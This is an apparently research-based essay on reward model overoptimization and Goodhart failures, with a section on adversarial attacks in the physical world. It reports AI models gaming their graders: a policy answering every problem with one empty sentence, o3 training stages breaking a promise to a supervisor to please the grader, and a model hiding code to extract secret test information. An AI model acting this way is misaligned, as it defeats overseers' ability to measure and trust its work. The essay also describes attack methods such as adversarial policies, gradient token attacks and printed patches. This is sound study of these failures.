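1. Let c = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²), the share of the score's variance that comes from true value.
2. The covariance of V and S is σ_V², because e is independent of V. The remainder V − cS therefore has a covariance with S of σ_V² − c(σ_V² + σ_e²), which is zero.
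3. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is.

This gives

E[V | S = s] = c · s

If the two variances are equal, c is one half, so an option that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average. If both variances are 1, the best of 100 options has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. More selection widens the gap between score and true value, but it also raises the true value.

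*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying each score by c, which makes the predictions accurate on average. But if every option has the same error variance, the ranking stays the same, so it doesn't lead to a better choice.

### Errors with heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. An error of more than 6 standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than 3. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, doubling x makes such an error only eight times rarer.

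Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting for extreme scores can then achieve nothing. Their result has these conditions:

- V and e are independent, and V has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large.
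- True value has a much thinner tail than error. Formally, t^p · P(V > t) / P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold t approaches the average true value of all options as t grows. A very high score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value, and because the error is independent of V, options with huge errors are no better on average than the rest.

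For example, suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Options scoring above 3 have an average true value of about 1.3, those scoring above 10 average about 0.3, and those scoring above 100 average about 0.03. As selection gets stricter, the average true value first rises, then falls back nearly to 0. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, higher scores among the top options go with lower true values.

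A limit on KL divergence does not prevent this. In the same example, the chance of an error above 10,000 is one in a trillion. A policy that produced such responses once in a thousand times would score about 15 higher on average, but its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, though training may not produce them.

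They showed that more selection raises true value without limit if the error is independent of true value and has a thin enough tail, and true value has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their counterexamples, true value V is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The error averages zero at every level of true value, and its tail is light. But only about one option in a billion has V above 6, while about one in 700 mediocre options has an error above 6. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre options, and the average true value of the selected options again approaches zero.

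Kwa and colleagues scored random strings and ordinary responses with two open reward models to check whether actual reward models have heavy tails. Most of the scores were close to normally distributed, though one model's results on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Later searches have found gibberish with much higher scores, but the starting policy would almost never produce it.

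### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human labels are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labelers, and its score counted as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized responses against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

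They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy itself. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gold score were:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

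Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

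"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses the calculation for normal variables to interpret the curves. If regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Instead it fell, and the paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. In its example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

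Kwa and colleagues considered heavy tails as another explanation, but the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They instead favor the explanation that error depends on true value, so that the responses the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. This is compatible with the other paper's explanation, because a proxy that overrates padded answers makes its largest errors on answers that padding has made worse. Neither paper tested its explanation directly.

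### Retraining and more data

The proxies in these experiments stayed fixed while the responses changed. Developers can instead collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance d into k rounds of this would add β · d · log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same and each round started from the previous round's policy.

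Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every variant they tested.

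The best variant trained each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the policy from its original version. Continuing from the last policy, the setup Gao and colleagues had assumed, worked worse because a policy that had overoptimized once rarely recovered, even when trained against a better reward model.

In 2026 Huang and colleagues tried an approach that needs no new human labels. They used the policy's internal activations to update a small part of the reward model at every training step. With one policy, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 72% to 79%, and the policy's win rate on a public test that corrects for response length rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. But the updates use the reward model's own rankings as labels, so they might not correct an error that dominates those rankings, such as a strong bonus for apologies.

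Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They proved that no policy can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

over the starting policy. K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. Doubling the data increases the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7.

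They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about equally well. Growth is slow either way, since the 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not test the law on policies trained by reinforcement learning or on human preferences.

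The limit also doesn't explain why true reward falls. In that model, true reward would level off if the planner's score were the best possible estimate from the data. It declines only if the score is systematically wrong somewhere the optimization can reach.

### Does the kind of error decide the kind of failure?

The two ways of describing errors may not match as neatly as they seem to. Meaningless errors look like noise, which suggests regressional Goodhart and a mild loss. Real patterns that break under optimization suggest extremal Goodhart and a reversal. A single feature is enough to test whether these pairings hold.

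Suppose a reward model adds one point for each unit of length above average. The true benefit of ℓ extra units is ℓ − 0.1ℓ², because extra detail helps at first and then becomes tiresome. Over ordinary lengths, the added reward and the true benefit are almost equal, so the model has learned a real pattern.

| Extra length | Score gained | True value gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
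| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | −7.5 |

The same feature causes a mild loss under light optimization and a reversal under heavy optimization. The true value has the shape of the best-of-n curve, with length in place of d, but this doesn't prove that length caused the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

Padding can fail earlier through causal Goodhart, a third mechanism on Manheim and Garrabrant's list. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as a case where changing the proxy may have no effect on the goal. If people liked long answers only for their information, even the first sentence of padding raises the score without raising the true value.

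Meaningless errors can also lead to different failures. If they are small, normally distributed and independent of true value, they only slow the improvement. If they are heavy-tailed, extreme selection brings the true value of the chosen response back to the average. If the largest errors fall on worthless responses, such as gibberish, that value can fall below the average.

Knowing that a reward model's errors are features, not bugs, helps predict whether a second reward model will share them, but it isn't enough to predict which Goodhart failure will occur. How the failure develops depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are, how they relate to true value, and how far the search goes.

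Tests at low optimization may not distinguish the cases. In the length example, the true gain at one unit is 10% smaller than the gain in proxy score, the same loss as under regressional Goodhart when true value makes up 90% of the score's variance. At five units, the true gain would be 4.5 under regressional Goodhart, but it is actually 2.5. The success of the best-of-n formula beyond n = 1,000 suggests that developers can sometimes predict a decline by measuring true value at several levels of optimization. This requires new judgments of the optimized responses, because the proxy score rises in both cases.

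## Does it matter that an attacker seeks errors and a planner seeks high scores?

Given the same options and evaluator, an attacker looks for the option with the largest evaluator error e, which is the score minus the true value V, while a planner looks for the option with the highest score, V + e. The attacker can target errors only because it knows the true value. Any errors the planner finds are by-products of its search for a good option.

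### How much error a planner picks up by accident

Even when an evaluator is right on average, the option a planner chooses tends to be worth less than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the score of every option is correct on average. Call the truly best option b and the option with the highest score w.

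1. The score of w is at least as high as the score of b, since w won.
2. The score of b averages V(b), so the winning score averages at least V(b).
3. V(w) can't exceed V(b), because b is the best option.

On average, then, the winning score is at least as high as the winner's true value, and it is higher whenever errors can affect which option wins. Smith and Winkler give an example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, in which three options are all worth zero and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages 0.85, all of which is error. This average overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, a conclusion that Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected some of their simulated figures. Their remedy is Bayesian adjustment, which *Embedded Agency* also suggests for regressional Goodhart.

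To compare a planner with an attacker, suppose 1,000 options have true values and errors drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker picks the option with the largest error, which averages 3.24. That option's true value averages zero, because true value is independent of error.

The planner picks the highest score. Scores have a variance of 2, so the highest one averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so each makes up half of that average.

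| Option | True value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's pick | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Planner's pick | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Truly best option | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Although the planner searches for high scores rather than errors, the error in its pick is 71% as large as the error in the attacker's. The planner also gets 71% of the best available true value. Its pick is worse than the average option only about once in 1,000 searches, whereas the attacker's pick is worse than average half the time.

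The two percentages need not be equal. Let c again be the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. For normal variables, the planner gets √c of the best true value, and its error is √(1 − c) of the attacker's. The planner's error is therefore much smaller than the attacker's when nearly all the variance comes from true value. It is almost as large when the options are about equally good, because nearly all the variance then comes from error.

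This gives a rough reading of the Wall experiments by Tian and colleagues, where the share of the differences in predicted cost that reflected true cost fell from 85% at iteration 10 to 44% at iteration 20. If the errors were normal and independent of true cost, the planner's error would have grown from 39% to 75% of the error a dedicated attacker could find among the same candidates, although the planner's objective never changed.

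Heavy-tailed errors make the planner and the attacker likely to choose the same option even when the options' true values differ a lot. If the 1,000 true values stay the same but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, the largest error is typically about 11, while hardly any true value exceeds 3. By a rough calculation, the planner and the attacker then choose the same option about four times in five, and the planner's pick has an average true value of only about 0.4. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that this average would approach zero as the number of options grows.

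### KataGo as planner and as victim

Go allows a direct comparison because both kinds of search have been run against the same learned network, KataGo's. The network has one output that suggests moves and another, the value network, that estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to choose a move. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and this training adjusted the suggestions toward the moves the search favored and the estimates toward the actual results of the games.

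*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's network without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, where each visit is one step of the tree search, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. If the search had mainly been finding errors in the value network, more search should have made KataGo weaker.

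Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary to beat KataGo, as follows:

1. Start with a random network. The attacker may query KataGo's network but has no access to its weights.
2. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learn only from the adversary's own moves.
3. During the adversary's tree search, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent plays as it does.
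4. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger opponent, first a later version of KataGo and then one that searches more.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power that went into KataGo. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

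Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the protected version and the last two for the ordinary one. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

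The adversary's objective was to win games, which isn't quite the same as maximizing evaluator error. But it loses to human amateurs, so it can beat KataGo only through KataGo's mistakes. Those mistakes were about as large as they could be, since KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other Go programs.

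KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Years of searching for high scores had not removed it, but a search for ways to beat KataGo found it. One likely reason is that both sides in self-play had the same weakness. A player that can't recognize when its own ring is in danger won't try to attack its opponent's ring either, so self-play rarely exposed the error. The discovery is good evidence that the objective of a search affects which errors it finds.

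One complication with this comparison is that a Go player has an opponent who can steer the game. The adversary led KataGo into positions where it would lose a ring of stones, which KataGo's planner was not searching for. A robot planning a route through an empty building has no such opponent, so the same kind of error might never matter.

Go is also unusually well suited to planners. When the search reaches the end of a game, the rules determine who has won, and the planner no longer depends on the value network. The rules also guide training, because KataGo's estimates must fit the results of finished games. If the search exploits an overrated position and then loses, training on that loss corrects the estimate. Human values have no equivalent rules, so a search over plans for a company or a city never reaches a state where a simple count gives the true value. KataGo's success therefore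 doesn't establish that searching against a model of human values would go equally well.

### Three tests of the same reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model scores only the whole response. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) tested process reward models with fixed edits, a gradient-based attack and ordinary policy training. The models came from two families, Skywork and Qwen, both trained on mathematics, and all scores ran from 0 to 1. Skywork estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its last estimate is the solution's score. Qwen looks for the first wrong step, and its lowest step score is the solution's score.

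In the fixed edits, a language model altered existing solutions in eight ways. Rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15. The researchers also paired solutions with the wrong question. Their charts show that Skywork detected the mismatch and Qwen mostly did not, but their table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen, so that part of the comparison is hard to rely on.

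The gradient attack was a targeted search. Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They used gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise these solutions' scores as much as possible, then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the next year's competition.

The third test used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on AIME problems. The process reward model's score was the only reward, and nobody was trying to fool that model.

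| Reward model | Score of new flawed solutions, before and after the attack | Score reached in policy training | Correct answers in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 → 0.92 | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.32 → 0.38 | Not tried | Not tried |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 → 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

Qwen failed completely in policy training, although it looked the safest of the three under the gradient attack. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen gave this sentence the maximum score because it contains no mistake.

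The attack probably missed this exploit because it could only add tokens. The flawed solution stayed in place, so Qwen could still find the bad step, whereas the policy could leave out the solution altogether. Tiwari and colleagues instead attribute the attack's failure to Qwen's scoring, which counts only the lowest step, since tokens that raise one step's score may lower another's. Even on the eight solutions used to train the attack, the added tokens lowered Qwen's score from 0.66 to 0.44. Because the optimizer did worse than adding nothing, its failure is weak evidence that no high-scoring tokens exist. The eight fixed edits could not have found the exploit either, because none of them removed the content of a solution.

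With Skywork, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded these solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain from training came from style.

A targeted attack thus doesn't set an upper limit on the errors that an ordinary search for high scores can find. The attacker's objective is more dangerous, but a planner or policy with more freedom can reach errors that the attacker can't. The experiment was harsh in one respect, however, because AIME problems were far too hard for such a small policy, which had almost no correct solutions to find. In terms of the 1,000 options, nearly all the variation in score among the solutions it could reach was error. A stronger policy or easier problems would have given the reward model more correct solutions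 to reward.

### When a model has beliefs about its grader

The policy that learned to write one empty sentence didn't need to know that a reward model existed, because training made high-scoring responses more common. A more capable language model can form beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and choose responses to score well. It may then know where the score differs from what the developers want, and that knowledge distinguishes an attacker from a planner.

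*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

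Behavior alone usually can't reveal this trait, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user act the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior. Telling a model in its instructions what the grader wants doesn't work well either, since it may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards one style of computer code and another authority prefers the opposite style.
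2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

The difference between the two rates is the grader gap, which is positive if the model follows the grader over the other authority. That other authority was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. It is needed because, in early trials, a model that learned only that European law favored a certain style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must favor it too (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader might adopt its style to help users.

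They checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps consistently favored the authority each copy was trained to please. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of the same open model to cheat on its tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

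They then tested several stages of one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish its task only with that tool.

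| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late stage, the model broke the promise nearly as often before it saw any of the added documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The dishonesty was therefore present before the documents, and adding them showed that it depended on what the model believed about the grader.

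These results don't carry over directly to publicly used models, which receive safety training. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* added that the contest over coding style may have been lopsided, because it is odd for a company's leadership to hold strong views on quotation marks. That objection applies less to the honesty experiment. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly programming, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

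### Why training might favor reward-seeking

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how traits spread. A trait becomes more common if it correlates with reproductive success. Reinforcement learning works similarly, with reward in place of offspring. Suppose 10% of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the others earn 0.5. If each round of training reproduced responses in proportion to their reward, the share that reason about the grader would rise to 15% after one round and to over half after five.

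Training can make a trait more common even when the reward function does not include it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes small language models whose reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common. Such changes can be fairly predictable. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a formula with one constant, fitted on a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

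Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., December 2026) develops this approach into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework defines measurable quantities for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several models and training setups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

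If 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 100 steps of reinforcement. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in all 100, and it gets all 10,000 steps if what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. In an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise made reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it was very rare at the start.

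The condition that a trait must carry over between environments is important, but it isn't specific to reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which is harmless, probably carries over too. Varied training could therefore strengthen general skill at least as much as attention to graders. Selection also acts only on traits that a model already shows at least occasionally, so equations of this kind don't explain where a trait comes from. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training would favor several motives equally, including reward-seeking, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

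A reward-seeking model still isn't an attacker in the strict sense. If an honest answer would score 10 and a worthless one 9, an attacker prefers the worthless answer because its score contains the larger error. A reward-seeker gives the honest answer, as it does whenever honest work scores highest. But it can find an error that scores higher than honest work more quickly than ordinary sampling would. If a policy produces a certain exploit once in a million responses, training needs about a million samples before it can reinforce that exploit. A model that understands its grader may write it on the first attempt.

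Some models already try to find out how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent tester, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. An agent that reads its own grading script has the same access as a white-box attacker, whatever its objective.

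## How far do physics and available actions protect a value model?

A system can exploit an evaluator's errors only if it can produce the inputs that trigger them. An attacker on an image classifier usually sets the pixels directly, but a planner can only choose actions, and physics determines the results. This should give a planner's value model some protection, because many of the inputs that would fool it may be impossible to produce.

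### Precision and reach

The inputs that an attacker or planner can actually bring about form its feasible set. For the usual attack on a picture x, the feasible set is

{ x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

For a planner in state s, it is

{ f(s, a₁, …, a_H) : every action is available }

where f gives the true result of the actions, not the world model's prediction f̂.

Suppose a robot's value model judges each plan by the picture the robot's camera takes at the end. An attacker may change all 150,528 values in that picture independently, but each by no more than 8/255. A planner can send the robot into another room, which changes almost every value by a large amount, but it can't change one pixel and leave its neighbors alone. The planner and the attacker can therefore each produce some pictures that the other can't.

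We can estimate the effect of the lost precision using the linear score that an attacker could move by about 47. If the robot has seven joints and plans 25 steps, its whole plan consists of 175 numbers, so small adjustments to the plan can move the picture in at most 175 independent directions. If those directions have no special relation to the weights, the best change of the same overall size as the attacker's moves the score by only about 47 × √(175/150,528), or 1.6. But the robot can make larger changes. A change ten times as large moves the score by about 16, though it probably changes the true value too.

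An attacker who makes small pixel changes can produce only some of the inputs a planner can reach, so a value model that withstands the attacker may still fail when a planner searches against it. The planner can't reach all of the attacker's inputs either, so a good record with planners doesn't guarantee resistance to pixel changes.

### What attackers may submit

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al.) sorts attackers into five classes by what they are allowed to submit to a model.

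| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets past both a face scanner and guards |
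| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Physical limits are a separate constraint from having to look natural. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show it any face, but has to be able to make that face physically. A planner is in much the same position. Its plans don't have to look natural, but it has to be able to carry them out.

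Most papers on defenses had assumed the first class or something close to it, where the attacker is given a randomly chosen picture and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real security problem that fit those rules. A popular example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that attacker could just knock the sign over or cover it with a bag.

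They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes. It was then the best defense of its kind. When they made large changes to the background alone, the digits stayed readable but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It typically took six tries to cause an error.

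Small changes to an input leave its correct label unchanged, so researchers can check a classifier's answer automatically. Testing a value model over a planner's feasible set is much harder than testing a classifier over an attacker's, because nobody has the correct answers for all the outcomes a planner might reach.

### Attacks that have to pass through a camera

Physical attacks show how much the physical world protects a model against a deliberate attacker. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone and ran a classifier on the photos. When they altered the pictures using the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 16/255, the classifier got about 36% right both before and after printing. A stronger attack, which took many small steps toward the least likely label, cut accuracy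 to 1% on the digital files. On the photos, accuracy recovered to 60%, close to the 71% for unaltered pictures, because the stronger attack relied on finer patterns and printing and photography destroyed most of them.

A car's camera also sees a road sign from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. One attack reduced a detector's success to 45% of its rate for unaltered signs at the shorter distance, but only to 96% at the longer one. A different attack, on a sign classifier, worked better from farther away, with relative detection falling from 70% to 23%. Lu and colleagues thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could make one that worked under most viewing conditions.

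Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by including the viewing conditions in the search. Their attack looks for an altered object x′ that solves

maximize E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is a random transformation, such as a change in angle, distance or lighting. The first average rewards objects that the classifier labels as y* under many transformations. The second penalizes the visible difference d from the original object x, with weight λ.

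They used this method to color a 3D-printed turtle and took 100 photos of it from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photos, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labeled a baseball colored by the same method as an espresso in 59 of 100 photos. Changes in viewpoint still gave some protection, because an attack that has to work from more viewpoints generally needs a larger change to the object.

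In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. A classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory photo and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the classifier received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's team showed that the stickers did not fool leading detectors. By December 2017, Lu's team had changed its mind about what was possible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made physical objects that did fool detectors, although their method needed large changes.

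Noise in the world therefore removes errors that depend on exact values, but a search that allows for the noise can find errors that survive it. Planning for noise is good engineering, but it should lead planners to select such errors too. Suppose a value model overrates one outcome by 10 points, but only if a robot's arm stops within a millimeter of a certain spot, which it does 5% of the time. The model overrates another outcome by 3 points whenever the arm stops within five centimeters, which it does 95% of the time. A planner that ignores the noise in its movements chooses the first outcome. One that averages over its likely movements expects 0.5 extra points from the first and 2.85 from the second, so it chooses the second.

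### Where physical attacks stand now

Whole systems have proved harder to fool than single classifiers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, two worked every time and 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%.

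One likely reason is that these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the camera might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works at each one independently 90% of the time, it succeeds overall only 12% of the time. An attack that makes the system detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once, so with a 10% chance at each of 20 moments, it succeeds 88% of the time. A planner's value model is more like the second case, because overrating a single plan among thousands can be enough to make the planner choose it.

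Attacks also still lose much of their effect when printed if the attacker doesn't account for printing. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), adversarial patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when added digitally, but only to 0.90 as printed stickers. Attacks that model the printing and photography can be far more effective. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that such attacks often reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero with changes too small to notice.

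An attacker's knowledge of the target also affects how well an attack survives printing. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 20,000 blank ballot bubbles altered to register as filled. Attacks designed without access to the classifier's internals lost more of their effect in print than attacks designed with that access. A planner that follows gradients has such access to its own value model.

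Recent attacks on robots place a printed pattern in the robot's camera view. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a patch 18 centimeters square cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. Making a robot do a specific thing the attacker chooses is harder. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a patch redirected an arm from picking up a toy bee to picking up a watch in 8 of 15 trials.

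Some of this damage may come from clutter. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimized patch with a random one in simulation. On the policy used to design the optimized patch, that patch lowered success from 95.5% to 32.5%, but the random patch alone lowered it to 62%. A second policy, to which the attack had no access, gives clearer evidence that the patch's design matters. The random patch lowered that policy's success only from 99% to 92%, while the optimized one lowered it to about 37%.

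*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) notes that movement smoothing and mechanical redundancy in a real robot partly compensate for disturbed decisions, although the paper's patch still made every tested run fail.

### Opponents that can only move their bodies

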